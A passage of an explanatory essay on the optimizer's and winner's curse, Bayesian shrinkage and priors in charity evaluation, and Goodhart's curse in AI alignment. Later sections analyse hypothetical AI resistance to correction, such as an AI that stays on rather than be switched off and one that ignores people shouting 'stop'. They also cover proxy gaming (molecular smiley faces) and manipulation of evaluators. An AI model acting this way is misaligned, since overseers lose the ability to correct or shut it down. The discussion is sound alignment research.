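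Cross-fitting is data splitting done twice. The analyst picks a winner with one half of the participants and estimates its value with the other half, then repeats this with the halves swapped and averages the two estimates. Like data splitting, it needs neither a prior nor a known σ.

Choosing the treatment with only half the data increases regret, though. Suppose there are 50 participants per treatment and the gap between the treatments is 0.2 standard deviations. The firm picks the worse treatment 16% of the time with all the data and 24% of the time with half. It can avoid the extra regret by choosing with all the data and using cross-fitting only for the forecast. The forecast is then too low by about 0.016 standard deviations, because it estimates the value of choices made with half the data. The uncorrected estimate would be too high by 0.048.

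Shrinkage works less well with only two treatments, because the analyst has to estimate τ from a single difference. When the treatments are equally good, that difference exceeds its standard error about 32% of the time. In these cases, where luck has favored the winner most, the analyst wrongly concludes that part of the difference is real.

Berman and colleagues then simulated tests on Optimizely, a platform for website experiments, with two to ten versions of a page and 5,700 visitors per test. They assumed, based on the platform's records, that 82% of new versions have no effect. With few versions, cross-fitting had the least bias and shrinkage had the lowest squared error. Shrinkage compared better on bias as the number of versions grew, because more versions give a better estimate of τ. As in the simulations with two treatments, choosing by the uncorrected averages had the lowest regret.

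Fresh data have the same weakness as a second analyst. With thirty options and the standard deviations from the earlier example (1 for true values, 1 for common mistakes and 0.5 for private errors), the highest estimate averages 3.06. A second estimate of that option would average 2.72, which looks reassuringly close, but the option's true value averages only 1.36. The drop between the two estimates is a fifth of the drop from the first estimate to the true value, because private errors make up only a fifth of the error variance.

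### Many similar cases and measurable noise

These methods suit schools, genetic variants and product experiments because there are many comparable cases and the noise in each estimate can be measured. Cross-fitting can work with few cases, but it still requires participants whose results are independent. Charity evaluators rarely have either hundreds of comparable programmes or reliable figures for all the sources of error.

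Deciding which cases are comparable takes judgement. Walters quotes Robbins's joke about jointly estimating facts about a butterfly in Ecuador, an oyster in Maryland and a star's temperature. The James–Stein theorem would apply even to these, but nobody has a reason to care about their total error. A more practical problem is that the noisier options may tend to have different true values from the rest, as speculative charities might. A single prior for the whole list is then wrong for both the noisier and the more precise options, and Walters warns that shrinkage may perform poorly.

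The collection of past cases also has to include the failures. Van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner’s Curse and the Need to Shrink*, plot more than a million results from medical papers, each divided by its standard error. Strikingly few lie between −2 and 2, where results are not statistically significant. Taking σ and τ as known, they also prove that the overestimation of results that pass a significance test gets worse as the standard error grows, and that shrinkage removes it for very strict tests.

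An analyst who learned τ from such a collection would shrink far too little. Suppose, as an extreme case, that no treatment has any effect and journals publish only results beyond ±1.96. The published results have an average square of about 5.6. Subtracting 1 for the noise gives a τ² of 4.6, and therefore an α of 0.82, when the right α is zero. To avoid this problem, van Zwet and Cator collected 732 results from 51 papers whose researchers had reported a first round of tests on every factor they considered, before dropping the weak ones. In that sample, results were most common near zero and became steadily rarer further out.

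## Whether a carefully stated prior is enough

Evaluators who can't learn m, τ and σ from data could still write down their best guesses and shrink the estimates accordingly. Charity evaluators have argued since 2011 about whether this is better than trusting the raw estimates. AI safety researchers have asked the same question about machines, which might search through far more options than any evaluator and follow their priors more strictly.

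### Priors for beers and for charities

In *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, Muehlhauser called the Bayesian correction "rather straightforward". He quoted Smith and Winkler's procedure but didn't explain where the probabilities would come from, and a reader objected that it wasn't obvious which prior to use.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, agreed that estimates need a prior but doubted that people could usually calculate the adjustment. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), he criticised donors who multiply several rough guesses and treat the result as a donation's value.

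One of his examples is an easy case. The website BeerAdvocate ranks beers by their reviews, and treats each beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with v reviews averaging R therefore scores

(vR + 10 × 3.66)/(v + 10).

A beer with three five-star reviews scores 3.97, and one with a hundred scores 4.88. These scores come from the usual shrinkage formula with α = v/(v + 10), where v is the number of reviews. Averaging v reviews divides the error variance by v, so ten is right if the variance of single reviews of a beer is ten times the variance of beers' true ratings. Karnofsky saw no formal reason to prefer ten to one or a hundred. But BeerAdvocate has millions of reviews, so it could estimate the ratio by comparing how much reviewers disagree about one beer with how much beers differ.

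Some choices hardly depend on how many extra reviews the prior counts for. Karnofsky compares a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars to one with three reviews averaging 5. If the average restaurant scores 3.66, the first one ranks higher as long as the prior counts for more than 0.7 extra reviews at that average score.

For charities, it isn't even clear what average to use. Karnofsky wondered whether to compare a deworming charity with other deworming charities, with health charities or with charities in general, and nobody had reliable figures for any of these groups. A commenter, David Barry, showed how much the estimated cost for a typical charity depends on τ. He took a published estimate that charities treating schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, could save a life for about $100. He assumed that this figure described a charity in the top 5%, and that costs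 followed a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale. The typical charity then saves a life for about $260 if the middle 95% of charities differ by a factor of 10, and for about $4,500 if they differ by a factor of 10,000. Barry thought that GiveWell believed in something like the wider spread, and that Giving What We Can, another group that recommended charities, believed in something like the narrower one.

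The shape of the prior can matter even more. Karnofsky discusses Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens to harm an enormous number of people if refused. He assumes a normal prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a claimed value of X with an error whose standard deviation is also X. The posterior mean is then

X/(X² + 1).

Suppose the prior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the error in a claim of X has standard deviation X. For large X the forecast is close to 1/X, so more extravagant claims deserve less weight. A claim of 10 gets a forecast of 0.10, and a claim of 1,000 gets 0.001. The philosopher Toby Ord, of Giving What We Can, objected in the comments on Karnofsky's post that a normal prior was wrong for such cases. If the prior is instead a Cauchy distribution with half its probability between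 −1 and 1, the forecast for a claim of 1,000 is about 0.95 rather than 0.001, and it stays near 0.95 as the claim grows. Karnofsky still thought a normal or log-normal prior was more reasonable, but nobody has the data to settle what the prior's far tail looks like.

Karnofsky preferred to rely on intuition, which he thought draws on far more information than he could write down. He also asked for more evidence when a proposal demanded more of him, and gave more weight to conclusions that several unrelated arguments supported. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, had worked out the mathematics for the post. He commented that its purpose was to show that raw estimates mislead, and he thought using it for precise calculations was too error-prone.

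### When the data for a prior don't exist

Christian Smith (not the Smith of Smith and Winkler) spent most of his roughly two and a half years at GiveWell in charge of its main cost-effectiveness analyses. In *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), he accepts that the correction may work very well for organisations with many past estimates and precise measurements of the results. But charities seldom have such records, because nobody has rigorously measured the impact of most programmes, most funders don't make explicit forecasts, and some causes are too new to have a history.

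He borrows the term "wrong-way reduction" from the writer David Chapman. It means replacing a hard problem with a simple procedure that requires something even harder to get. Here the hard problem is how far to trust a shaky estimate, and the procedure requires a probability distribution for the values of options that nobody has measured.

Christian Smith tried to estimate the chance that someone will develop whole-brain emulation, a working software copy of a brain, in his lifetime. He thought of 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100, and compromised on 1 in 1,000. An evaluator equally unsure about τ could arrive at almost any shrinkage factor α between 0 and 1. Suppose σ is 200 lives per million dollars and the evaluator's guesses for τ range from 20 to 2,000. Then α ranges from 0.01 to 0.99, and a programme with an estimate of 600 could have a forecast of 6 or 594. Compromising on a τ of 200 gives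 a forecast of 300, which depends more on that compromise than on the programme.

He also rejects the idea that someone who knows nothing should treat all possibilities as equally likely. Suppose trials show that a vitamin supplement works at one dose, and a charity hands out three times as much. An evaluator could assume a 50% chance that the benefit more than triples and a 50% chance that it doesn't, but would do better to talk to vitamin experts.

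Christian Smith is also dissatisfied with Karnofsky's reliance on intuition. Anyone who can describe their prior can do the calculation, even if they can't justify the prior. If they can't describe it, they are using ordinary good judgement, and calling this a Bayesian adjustment makes it sound more reliable than it is. Smith recommends favouring options that look good under several different models, and funding work that produces observable results soon. Insecticide-treated bed nets look good under several models. Trials found that they reduce deaths, malaria tends to decline where people receive them, and there is separate evidence that the insecticide kills mosquitoes and that nets reduce bites.

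### Replies to Christian Smith

In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), the commenter Kyle argued that a Bayesian always has a prior. He said that someone unsure which of several priors to use has a mixture of them as their prior.

Someone's choices limit what prior they could be acting on. Suppose the prior mean is zero and σ is 200. An evaluator who turns down a programme with an estimate of 600 in favour of one known to save 190 lives is acting as if α were below 0.32, and therefore as if τ were below about 136. Someone who takes every estimate at face value is acting as if τ were enormous. An evaluator who refuses to state a prior still makes an assumption of this kind, and other people find it harder to criticise.

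Kyle also thought that critics should explain what makes a prior good, or name a better rule. Ranking options by gut feeling, or by the number of models under which they look good, still favors options that were overestimated by chance. Christian Smith agreed that he had no complete solution, but pointed out that venture capitalists rarely use Bayesian calculations, although they would profit from better decisions. Kyle, who had interned at a small venture capital firm, replied that its estimates were cruder than those of charity evaluators and that he had never heard anyone there mention the optimizer's curse. Neither had evidence about whether investors would do better with explicit priors.

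Another commenter used coins to show that Smith and Winkler's proof does not protect against a bad prior. Suppose a player wants to choose the coin most likely to land heads. One coin is known to land heads 70% of the time. Thirty others are fair, but the player doesn't know this. They treat every frequency of heads between 0 and 100% as equally likely for each of the thirty, then flip each one twice. A coin that lands heads both times gets a posterior mean of 75%. At least one of the thirty does so 99.98% of the time, so the player almost always chooses a fair coin over the 70% coin.

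Kyle replied that any method of reasoning fails if its assumptions are wrong. This is true, but it means people need evidence, separate from the proof, that their prior is roughly right.

### GiveWell's adjustments

GiveWell makes its adjustments by judgement, one input at a time. Noah Haber, a winner of GiveWell's contest for criticisms of its work, recommended describing each input with a probability distribution, simulating the results, and ranking programmes by a low percentile, such as the 20th. The blog post *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification* also argues for quantifying all the uncertainty, partly because this would allow explicit Bayesian adjustments. GiveWell staff replied in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (2023) that they already discount doubtful inputs, so Haber's rule would penalise uncertain programmes twice.

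Ranking programmes by a fixed percentile can favour speculative ones too much or too little. In titotal's example, a well-studied programme has an estimate of 250 and a correct forecast of 200, while a speculative programme has an estimate of 600 and a correct forecast of 120. With normal errors, the 20th percentile is 0.84 standard deviations below the mean, so the raw estimates fall to 208 and 432. The speculative programme still ranks higher, despite its lower correct forecast. If the evaluator instead shrinks the estimates first and then takes the 20th percentile of each posterior, the well-studied programme gets 162. A speculative programme with an estimate of 1,100 gets only 145, although its correct forecast of 220 makes it the better choice.

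GiveWell's staff adjust inputs because they find it easier to judge how much deworming could plausibly affect adult incomes than how cost-effective a whole deworming programme should be. They discount the deworming evidence heavily but take the results for seasonal malaria drugs more or less at face value, because several good trials agreed.

This works only if somebody remembers to be sceptical. GiveWell reduced the estimated benefit of bed nets by 59% in Chad because mosquitoes there resist insecticide, but by only 14% in neighbouring Nigeria. The figures were simple averages of very noisy tests. In many countries, the share of mosquitoes that died ranged from 0% to 100%. GiveWell now thinks that most of the variation is probably noise and that it may have sent too little money to Chad. Similarly, its figures implied that the rotavirus vaccine could prevent only 2% of childhood deaths from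 diarrhoea in the Indian state of Bihar, compared with 36% in the Nigerian state of Bauchi, although an Indian trial had found that the vaccine reduced severe gastroenteritis by 54%.

GiveWell acknowledges it doesn't know whether its discounts bring it closer to the truth, because it rarely observes the true values. It has since begun to compare forecasts with results. *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), a GiveWell webinar transcript, describes a $17 million grant to New Incentives, which pays caregivers in northern Nigeria to have children vaccinated. GiveWell expected the grant to prevent about 4,000 deaths and now believes it prevented about 8,000, mainly because enrolling a child cost half as much as forecast. But when another programme installed chlorine dispensers near water sources, only about a third as many people treated their water as GiveWell had expected. Alex Cohen, a program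 director, called the estimates "pretty noisy" and warned against reading much into the difference between a score of 8 and a threshold of 10.

These comparisons are a useful start on measuring σ, but they cover only some of the errors. GiveWell checked what New Incentives spent and how many children it enrolled, but had no new trial of whether the programme reduces deaths, so a mistake about the benefit of vaccination would affect both the forecast and the revised figure. Part of the saving also came from a fall in Nigeria's currency, which was luck rather than a flaw in the analysis. The checks can contain mistakes too. Twelve days after publishing its first reviews, GiveWell discovered an error in the one on New Incentives and corrected the reviews.

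### Whether a rough correction is better than none

titotal lists five things that an evaluator would have to know: the spread of the true effects, the spread of the errors, how the errors are correlated, the shapes of the distributions, and how far later scrutiny has already lowered the top estimates. Good data on these exist mainly where uncertainty is low, so the evaluators who most need the correction are the least able to calculate it. titotal warns that correcting introduces new errors and could make things worse, but doesn't think gut feeling is a way out, since it adds another source of error. GiveWell's decision to limit one of its funds to programmes with many randomized trials avoids most of the problem, at the price of leaving out everything else.

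In the normal model, we can calculate when a bad guess is worse than no correction. Suppose the options share one prior and one σ, and the evaluator has the right prior mean but uses a factor of α′ instead of α. This adds

(α′ − α)² × (τ² + σ²)

to the average squared error of the forecasts. Making no correction is the same as using a factor of 1, so a guess improves the forecasts if it is closer to α than 1 is. For titotal's speculative programmes, α is 0.2, and any guess from 0 up to 1 is an improvement. The same is true of any options whose errors are larger than their real differences. For the well-studied programmes, α is 0.8, so a guess below 0.6 does more harm than good. A rough correction is therefore most likely to backfire where the estimates were already fairly accurate.

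This is a good argument for shrinking speculative forecasts even when nobody can measure σ. It doesn't extend so easily to choices, because an evaluator who guesses a different shrinkage factor for each option also changes how the options rank. The argument also assumes that the prior mean and the normal shape are correct.

### Learning without the right hypothesis

People who start with a poor prior might hope to improve it as they gather evidence. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), Abram Demski, who studies the theory of artificial agents, withdrew his earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning eliminates the predictable disappointment that comes from choosing the highest estimate.

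He starts from the fact that the proof of zero disappointment assumes a correct prior. Few people would claim to have one, so theorists usually make a weaker assumption called realizability, that one of the hypotheses under consideration is true. That is enough for learning to work well. If the true hypothesis starts with probability w, the whole mixture of hypotheses gives the observations at least w times the probability that the true hypothesis gives them. If w is one in a thousand, the true hypothesis gives the full set of observations at most a thousand times the probability that the mixture does. Over many thousands of observations, the average difference per forecast becomes tiny.

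Without realizability, Bayesian updating doesn't guarantee calibration. Suppose an agent considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads 40% of the time or 60% of the time, and the coin is actually fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 10,000 flips, the agent will usually be more than a million to one in favour of one hypothesis, and chance imbalances in later flips will eventually make it just as confident in the other. While it believes in 60%, it will pay up to 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on heads and is worth only 50 cents, and more flips won't correct this kind of error.

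An agent that kept a record of its forecasts would find that heads came up only half the time when it had given heads a 60% chance, and it could lower those forecasts without knowing why they were wrong. Demski therefore thinks that learning methods with calibration guarantees deal with this kind of disappointment better than Bayesian updating alone. But these methods need past cases to learn from, so they help little with extreme values that the agent has rarely or never met.

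A broader prior isn't always the answer. The player with thirty coins treated all frequencies as equally likely, but also treated the coins as unrelated, so flips of one coin were no evidence about another. This prior gave zero probability to all thirty coins being fair, and Bayes' rule can't raise a probability that starts at zero. If the player had considered that possibility, the sixty flips would typically have favoured it over the original assumption by about six to one. With three hundred coins, the odds would have been tens of millions to one.

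Demski's last premise is that an agent is a small part of the world it reasons about. The agent's hypotheses have to fit inside the agent, so none of them can exactly describe the whole world, which includes the agent. He concludes that such an agent can't assume realizability.

This conclusion is less worrying for a charity evaluator, who needs a shrinkage factor close to the right one rather than an exact description of the world. Using 0.25 instead of 0.2, for example, makes forecasts 25% too high. Demski's argument removes a guarantee but doesn't show how large the resulting errors are. He is concerned with powerful optimizers. He suspects that an agent with imperfect beliefs can safely optimize only so hard, and that more accurate beliefs raise this limit without removing it.

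### Armstrong's reply

Demski was responding partly to Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher who had proposed making AI systems uncertain about what people value. Such a system would consider many utility functions, which score outcomes by how good they are, and choose the action with the highest average score. Demski objected that the other functions could outweigh the true one even if the system considered it. Suppose the true function has a probability of 0.4 and all scores run from 0 to 1. An action that scores 0 on the true function and 1 on all the others averages 0.6, so it beats an action that scores 1 on the true function and 0 on the others, which averages 0.4. In the worst case, the true function is guaranteed to influence the choice only if its probability is above one half.

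In the comments on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Armstrong agreed that his approach needs realizability, but thought he could get it by definition. He would define human preferences as the output of a specified process that constructs them from observations, and include every possible output in the set of hypotheses. He also thought that a system doesn't have to foresee every problem, as long as it will recognise problems when they arise.

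His third point was that the one-half threshold applies only if value is roughly proportional to resources. Suppose an AI system divides its resources between two possible goals and assigns the true one a probability of 40%. If value is proportional to resources, the system gives everything to the other goal. If value rises with the square root of resources, so that each additional unit adds less value, the true goal gets 31% of the resources and achieves 55% of its maximum value. Armstrong expects human values to resemble the second case, because people lose a great deal when any one important thing disappears. But the protection weakens as the probability falls, and at 10% the true goal achieves only 11% of its maximum value.

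Demski still preferred methods that work without realizability, because they don't require an enormous set of hypotheses and because he doubted that humans have an exact utility function to include in one. He said he hadn't fully absorbed the idea of defining values by a process, and might change his mind. He agreed that further assumptions could help, but hoped to base them on how a system learns. He reasoned that utility functions that all fit the same evidence about people should agree about a lot, so it should be hard to satisfy most of them while completely failing another. He didn't think this was quite enough. Both men accepted that representing more of the uncertainty helps, but left open whether it can solve the problem completely.

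### Mistakes in the error model

The *AISC team report* (2023), from the research programme AI Safety Camp, examines the same question with simple models. It finds that an agent with well-calibrated beliefs always does best by choosing the action with the highest expected utility, but that in some situations the result is very sensitive to the prior, and a mistake in the prior can greatly reduce the true value obtained. The actions that look best also tend to lie outside the region where the designers have data, which is where the agent relies most on its prior.

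An agent with estimated beliefs still faces the optimizer's curse. It wants to maximize the correct posterior mean but has only an approximation to it. Choosing the option with the highest approximation selects for errors in the agent's beliefs, just as choosing the option with the highest estimate selects for errors in the estimates.

Titotal's thirty speculative programmes show how this can happen. The correct factor for each is 0.2. Suppose an evaluator judges each programme's reliability separately and, by chance, uses 0.1 for half of them and 0.3 for the rest. The factors are right on average, but the programme with the highest forecast nearly always comes from the group with a factor of 0.3. Its forecast averages about 117 lives, but it saves about 78. An evaluator who used 0.2 throughout would have forecast 91 and saved 91. The mistakes about reliability were unbiased, but they brought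 back part of the curse and led to a worse choice.

The evaluator could also model their uncertainty about the factors, but that model would be an approximation too. The team doubted that adding more levels would help, since an agent that knew how to improve its beliefs this way should have done so at the first level. In the charity example, it would be enough for the evaluator to know that their judgements of reliability were worthless, because they could then use the same factor for every programme. To know this, they would need evidence of how well those judgements had worked in the past.

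### Deciding without probabilities

Ben-Haim proposes giving up the prior and choosing the option that can withstand the largest errors. This is an application of his info-gap theory, a method for making decisions without probabilities. The decision maker sets a minimum acceptable value q and gives each option an error scale s, which describes how uncertain its estimate is relative to the others. An option's robustness is the number of error scales by which its estimate could be too high without its true value falling below q:

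robustness = (V − q)/s,

or zero if that is negative. The decision maker picks the most robust option.

The evaluator's choice depends on how many lives per million dollars they require a programme to save. Suppose the error scales for titotal's two programmes are 50 for the well-studied one and 200 for the speculative one. If the evaluator requires at least 100, the well-studied programme, with an estimate of 250, has a robustness of 3, and the speculative one, with an estimate of 600, has a robustness of 2.5, so the evaluator prefers the well-studied programme. If they require 190, the figures are 1.2 and 2.05, so they prefer the speculative one. The preference switches at a requirement of about 133.

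An evaluator using this method doesn't need to know the absolute size of the errors. If every error scale is half what it should be, every option's robustness doubles and the ranking stays the same. With shrinkage, halving every σ changes some shrinkage factors much more than others and can reorder the options.

The drawback is that the method uses the estimates without adjusting them. Ben-Haim shows that under some conditions the most robust option is also the one most likely to meet the requirement. This holds, for example, if true values are normally distributed around the estimates with standard deviations proportional to s, but that amounts to a very wide prior. With titotal's actual prior, the well-studied programme has a 59% chance of saving at least 190 lives and the speculative one only 22%, yet the method ranks the speculative one higher. At a requirement of 100, it favours the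 programme that is more likely to succeed. The method also doesn't help with forecasting. An option has zero robustness against a requirement equal to its own estimate, so a decision maker who wants any robustness has to settle for less than the estimate, but the method gives no way to work out how much less to expect.

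## How a wide search finds the flaws in an error model

When an evaluator misjudged the reliability of thirty charity programmes, part of the optimizer's curse came back. On a much longer list, a few serious misjudgements can bring back nearly all of it. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues this in *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on Arbital, a reference website about AI alignment. He expects a very wide search to select any options whose assumed prior or error sizes are badly wrong.

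One of his examples has ten possible actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. The other five each lose $20, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. The action with the highest estimate is one of the bad ones about 90% of the time.

Shrinkage fixes this only if the evaluator knows which errors are large, as on titotal's mixed list of charity programmes. The ten true values have a mean of −$5 and a standard deviation of $15, so the correct shrinkage factor is 0.98 for the good actions and 0.02 for the bad ones. A bad action would need an estimate of about $770 to win, which almost never happens.

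### When 1% of the error sizes are wrong

Half the estimates in that example are unreliable, which would be hard to overlook. In a wide search, a much smaller fraction is enough to cause the same problem. Suppose true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the evaluator assumes that all errors also have a standard deviation of 1, so they halve every estimate. This is right for 99% of the options, but the errors for the other 1% have a standard deviation of 10.

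| Number of options | Chance that a noisy option wins | Winner's forecast | Winner's true value | True value if the evaluator knew every error size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4% | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 30% | 2.9 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 96% | 7.6 | 0.2 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 12.6 | 0.2 | 2.7 |

A list of ten options usually contains no noisy ones, but a list of a thousand contains about ten. The highest estimate among the noisy options is then typically about 15, while the highest among the ordinary options is only about 4.6. If exactly ten of the thousand are noisy, one of them has the highest estimate overall 98% of the time. The evaluator halves the estimate of 15 and forecasts a value of 7 or 8. The correct factor for a noisy option is 1/101, so the chosen option is worth about 0.15 on average.

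A wider search always finds a better option if the evaluator uses the right error sizes. When the sizes are wrong, the winner's true value peaks at about 1.3, with around fifty options, and then falls. An evaluator with the wrong sizes would therefore do better to consider fifty options than a thousand, even though their error model is equally wrong in both cases.

Selection exposes understated errors but not overstated ones. If the evaluator had overstated the errors of some options, their estimates would be shrunk too much and they would rarely win. Random checks could easily miss understated errors as well. If the evaluator checked fifty randomly chosen options against their true values, there would be a 61% chance of finding no noisy ones, whereas checking the winner of a wide search would reveal the mistake almost at once.

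In this example, the evaluator should be able to tell from the estimate alone that something is wrong, because 15 is more than ten standard deviations from the mean under their own error model. Smaller mistakes in the error model are harder to notice but do less harm. If the noisy options' errors had a standard deviation of 3 instead of 10, a noisy option would win a search of a thousand options about half the time, with a forecast of about 3 and a true value of about 0.6.

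The evaluator could also allow for a 1% chance that any given estimate is noisy. As with the rare failures discussed earlier, they would then distrust the very highest estimates. In a search of a thousand options, they would usually choose one worth about 1.9, not far below the 2.3 they could get if they knew which options were noisy. This works because the allowance is correct. Yudkowsky's argument applies again if the allowance is wrong for some options.

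He adds that a search doesn't have to list its options. Software may improve a plan step by step, making changes that raise the estimate. It never looks at most of the possible plans, but it still tends to move toward ones whose value is overestimated.

### Calibrated models that promise false gains

Error models can also fail in this way when the estimates look excellent. Researchers often train a model on past cases, use it to choose the best treatment for each person, and then use a model to predict how much those choices will help. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) found 55 papers from the past decade of *Management Science* that reported gains from such choices, and all but two relied on a model to predict them.

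To test the method, Bastani and colleagues simulated a programme that assigns refugees to cities to help more of them find work. In the simulation, no assignment could do better than a random one, yet the standard method produced stable estimates of about a 60% gain. Published estimates for real refugee programmes, made with similar methods, range from 22% to 75%. The real programmes may still produce gains. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism privately, one of the teams behind those estimates produced new ones that don't depend on a predictive model, and these did show gains.

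An example shows how calibrated forecasts can go wrong. Suppose refugees' chances of finding work depend on their language skills and education, but not on which city they live in. The chance is 70% for people with both advantages, 50% for people with one, and 30% for people with neither, and the four groups are equally large. The model for city A uses only language and forecasts 60% for people who speak it well and 40% for the rest. The model for city B does the same with education. If refugees are assigned to cities at random, both models are perfectly calibrated.

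If each person goes to the city with the higher forecast, everyone with at least one advantage gets a forecast of 60% and the rest get 40%, so the models predict that 55% will find work. The true figure is 50% under any assignment. People with only one advantage always go to the city whose model overestimates their chances. More data would not help, and neither would using separate data to choose and evaluate the assignment, because both sets would produce the same two models.

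Bastani and colleagues show that shrinkage itself can cause this problem. Many statistical models pull their estimates toward zero to avoid fitting noise. The resulting bias may be small across past cases but large across the cases that the new choices create. If past assignments were random with known probabilities, analysts can evaluate a new rule without relying on a model. They look only at people who happened to get the assignment the rule would have given them, and give more weight to those whose assignment was unlikely. The estimate is unbiased if the analysts choose the rule using other data, but it can be very noisy when there are many possible assignments.

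### The gap between a formal target and real values

So far, the estimates have been estimates of the right thing. Yudkowsky's second point is about AI systems whose designers try to specify what people value and get it partly wrong. Let T be an option's score on the formal target that the designers gave the system, and as before let V be the system's estimate and μ the option's true value, here its value to people. The total error then has two parts:

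V − μ = (V − T) + (T − μ).

The first part is the system's uncertainty about its target, T, which shrinks as the system learns. The second part is the gap between T and what people value. Learning does not change this gap, because more evidence about T only makes V a better estimate of T.

Suppose true values and the gaps between T and true value are independent, both have a standard deviation of 1, and the system searches a thousand options. If its estimates of T have errors with a standard deviation of 2, and it shrinks them correctly for those errors, it forecasts about 2.6 for the top option, which is worth about 1.3. Once it knows T exactly, it stops shrinking and forecasts about 4.6 for an option worth about 2.3. This option is better, but the forecast is still twice the true value, and the system now treats it as certain.

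In this calculation, the gaps are no larger for some options than for others. Yudkowsky worries about the case in which the system's early uncertainty had kept it away from options with large gaps. He imagines an AI whose designers define human values in terms of human brains. At first it knows little about brains, so it treats what people say and do as evidence about its target, and takes notice if someone warns it not to kill the housecat. Later it scans a brain in complete detail and finds that the definition favours giving people heroin, because that is what brains want most. The definition was always wrong, but the AI is now certain what it favours, so people shouting "stop" no longer gives it new evidence about its target.

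One proposed safeguard is to make an AI avoid options whose value it is unsure about. This assumes that the system is unsure wherever the gap is large. Yudkowsky expects a wide search to find exceptions, where the system underestimates its own uncertainty or knows its target well but the target is wrong. Making the uncertainty permanent doesn't help, since a system that can't learn about its target from people has no reason to listen to them. Extreme caution doesn't help either, because the system might never act. Its programmers might then relax the caution in cases that seem safe, and the search would find the flaws in their idea of "safe".

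Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* applies the argument to off switches. Suppose an AI is unsure which of three goals is right, but believes that people know. It starts pursuing the first goal, sees its programmers reaching for the switch, and concludes that the first goal was wrong. A compromise between the other two would score, say, 5 out of 10 on the right goal, while people left to themselves would score 6. Letting them switch it off is therefore better than compromising, but the AI may do better still by staying on, watching people until it knows which goal is right, and then scoring 9.

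If one of the three goals is what people value, the AI's resistance might not harm them. The danger is that none of the goals is right, because the AI would then learn everything it could and still pursue the wrong one. Armstrong hoped to avoid this by defining human values as the output of a specified process. That makes T correct by definition but leaves open whether people would agree with the definition.

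### When the highest estimate is still the best choice

Yudkowsky's article includes a counterexample from Scott Garrabrant, another AI safety researcher. If true values and estimates are jointly normal and positively correlated, the option with the highest estimate is still the best choice, and a wider search finds better options. Garrabrant's *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse* (2017) treats overestimating the chosen option in this case as the mildest form of the problem.

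This holds even for many errors that depend on the true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let the true values and errors have a covariance of c. For a high bar t, the options with estimates above t are worth on average about

t × (τ² + c)/(τ² + σ² + 2c).

When c is zero, the fraction is the shrinkage factor α. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that true values vary more than errors, which guarantees that the fraction is positive. Normality alone does not guarantee this. If τ is 1, σ is 2 and c is −1.5, the fraction is −0.25, and the options with the highest estimates tend to be the worst ones.

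The normal model also gives every option the same error distribution, so it leaves out the flaw Yudkowsky describes. In the example where 1% of the options are noisy, true values and estimates are positively correlated but not jointly normal. The correlation comes mainly from the ordinary options, while a wide search mostly selects the noisy ones.

Garrabrant gives a simpler example of how a correlation can fail for the highest estimates. Suppose an estimate is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 1,000, and the true value equals the estimate, except that an option with an estimate of 1,000 is worth 0. The correlation is above 0.99. Someone who looks at twenty random options has only a 2% chance of seeing the bad one, but someone who searches all of them and picks the highest estimate will choose it.

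Arbital gives a less artificial example, an AI trained to produce smiles because happy people smile. Optimizing for happiness would also produce smiles, but the AI could produce far more by making tiny molecular smiley faces, which would make nobody happier. Smiles seemed a good measure because they go with happiness in ordinary life, but they don't in the extreme cases that a powerful optimizer could create. Yudkowsky acknowledges that nobody had convincingly stated the exact conditions under which this happens.

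In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Thomas and Kwa (2023) write that they once found the normal model reassuring but came to think it "a little too rosy", because it makes extreme values much rarer than they usually are in reality. Their theorems about tails, a first version of those in Kwa and colleagues' later paper, also assume that errors are independent of true values. Thomas and Kwa doubt that assumption because ambitious plans are likely to have larger effects and to be harder to evaluate, although some excellent plans, like formal proofs, may be easy to check. A reader made the stronger objection that a human expert may judge ordinary research proposals well, but superhumanly clever manipulation in a proposal could make a bad idea look excellent, an error nothing like random noise.

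### Whether optimizers do worse than others

The optimizer's curse means that chosen options tend to disappoint, but this alone doesn't show that people who optimize end up worse off than people who don't. That depends on how the errors are related to the true values. Thomas and Kwa point out that if the two are independent, selecting for high estimates gives results that are, on average, no worse than choosing at random. This holds in the example where 1% of options are noisy, because the noise is equally likely to affect good and bad ones. The winner of a search of a thousand is worth only 0.2, but that is still more than a random option, which is worth 0.

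In Yudkowsky's example of ten actions, by contrast, the bad actions have the noisy estimates. Choosing at random loses $5 on average, and choosing the action with the highest estimate loses about $17, even though every estimate is unbiased. Majka and El-Mhamdi describe a more extreme case. True values have a minimum of 0 and an average of 1, while the errors are heavy-tailed and tend to be largest for the least valuable options. As the estimate required for selection rises, the average true value of the options that qualify falls toward 0.

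### Agents that try not to fool themselves

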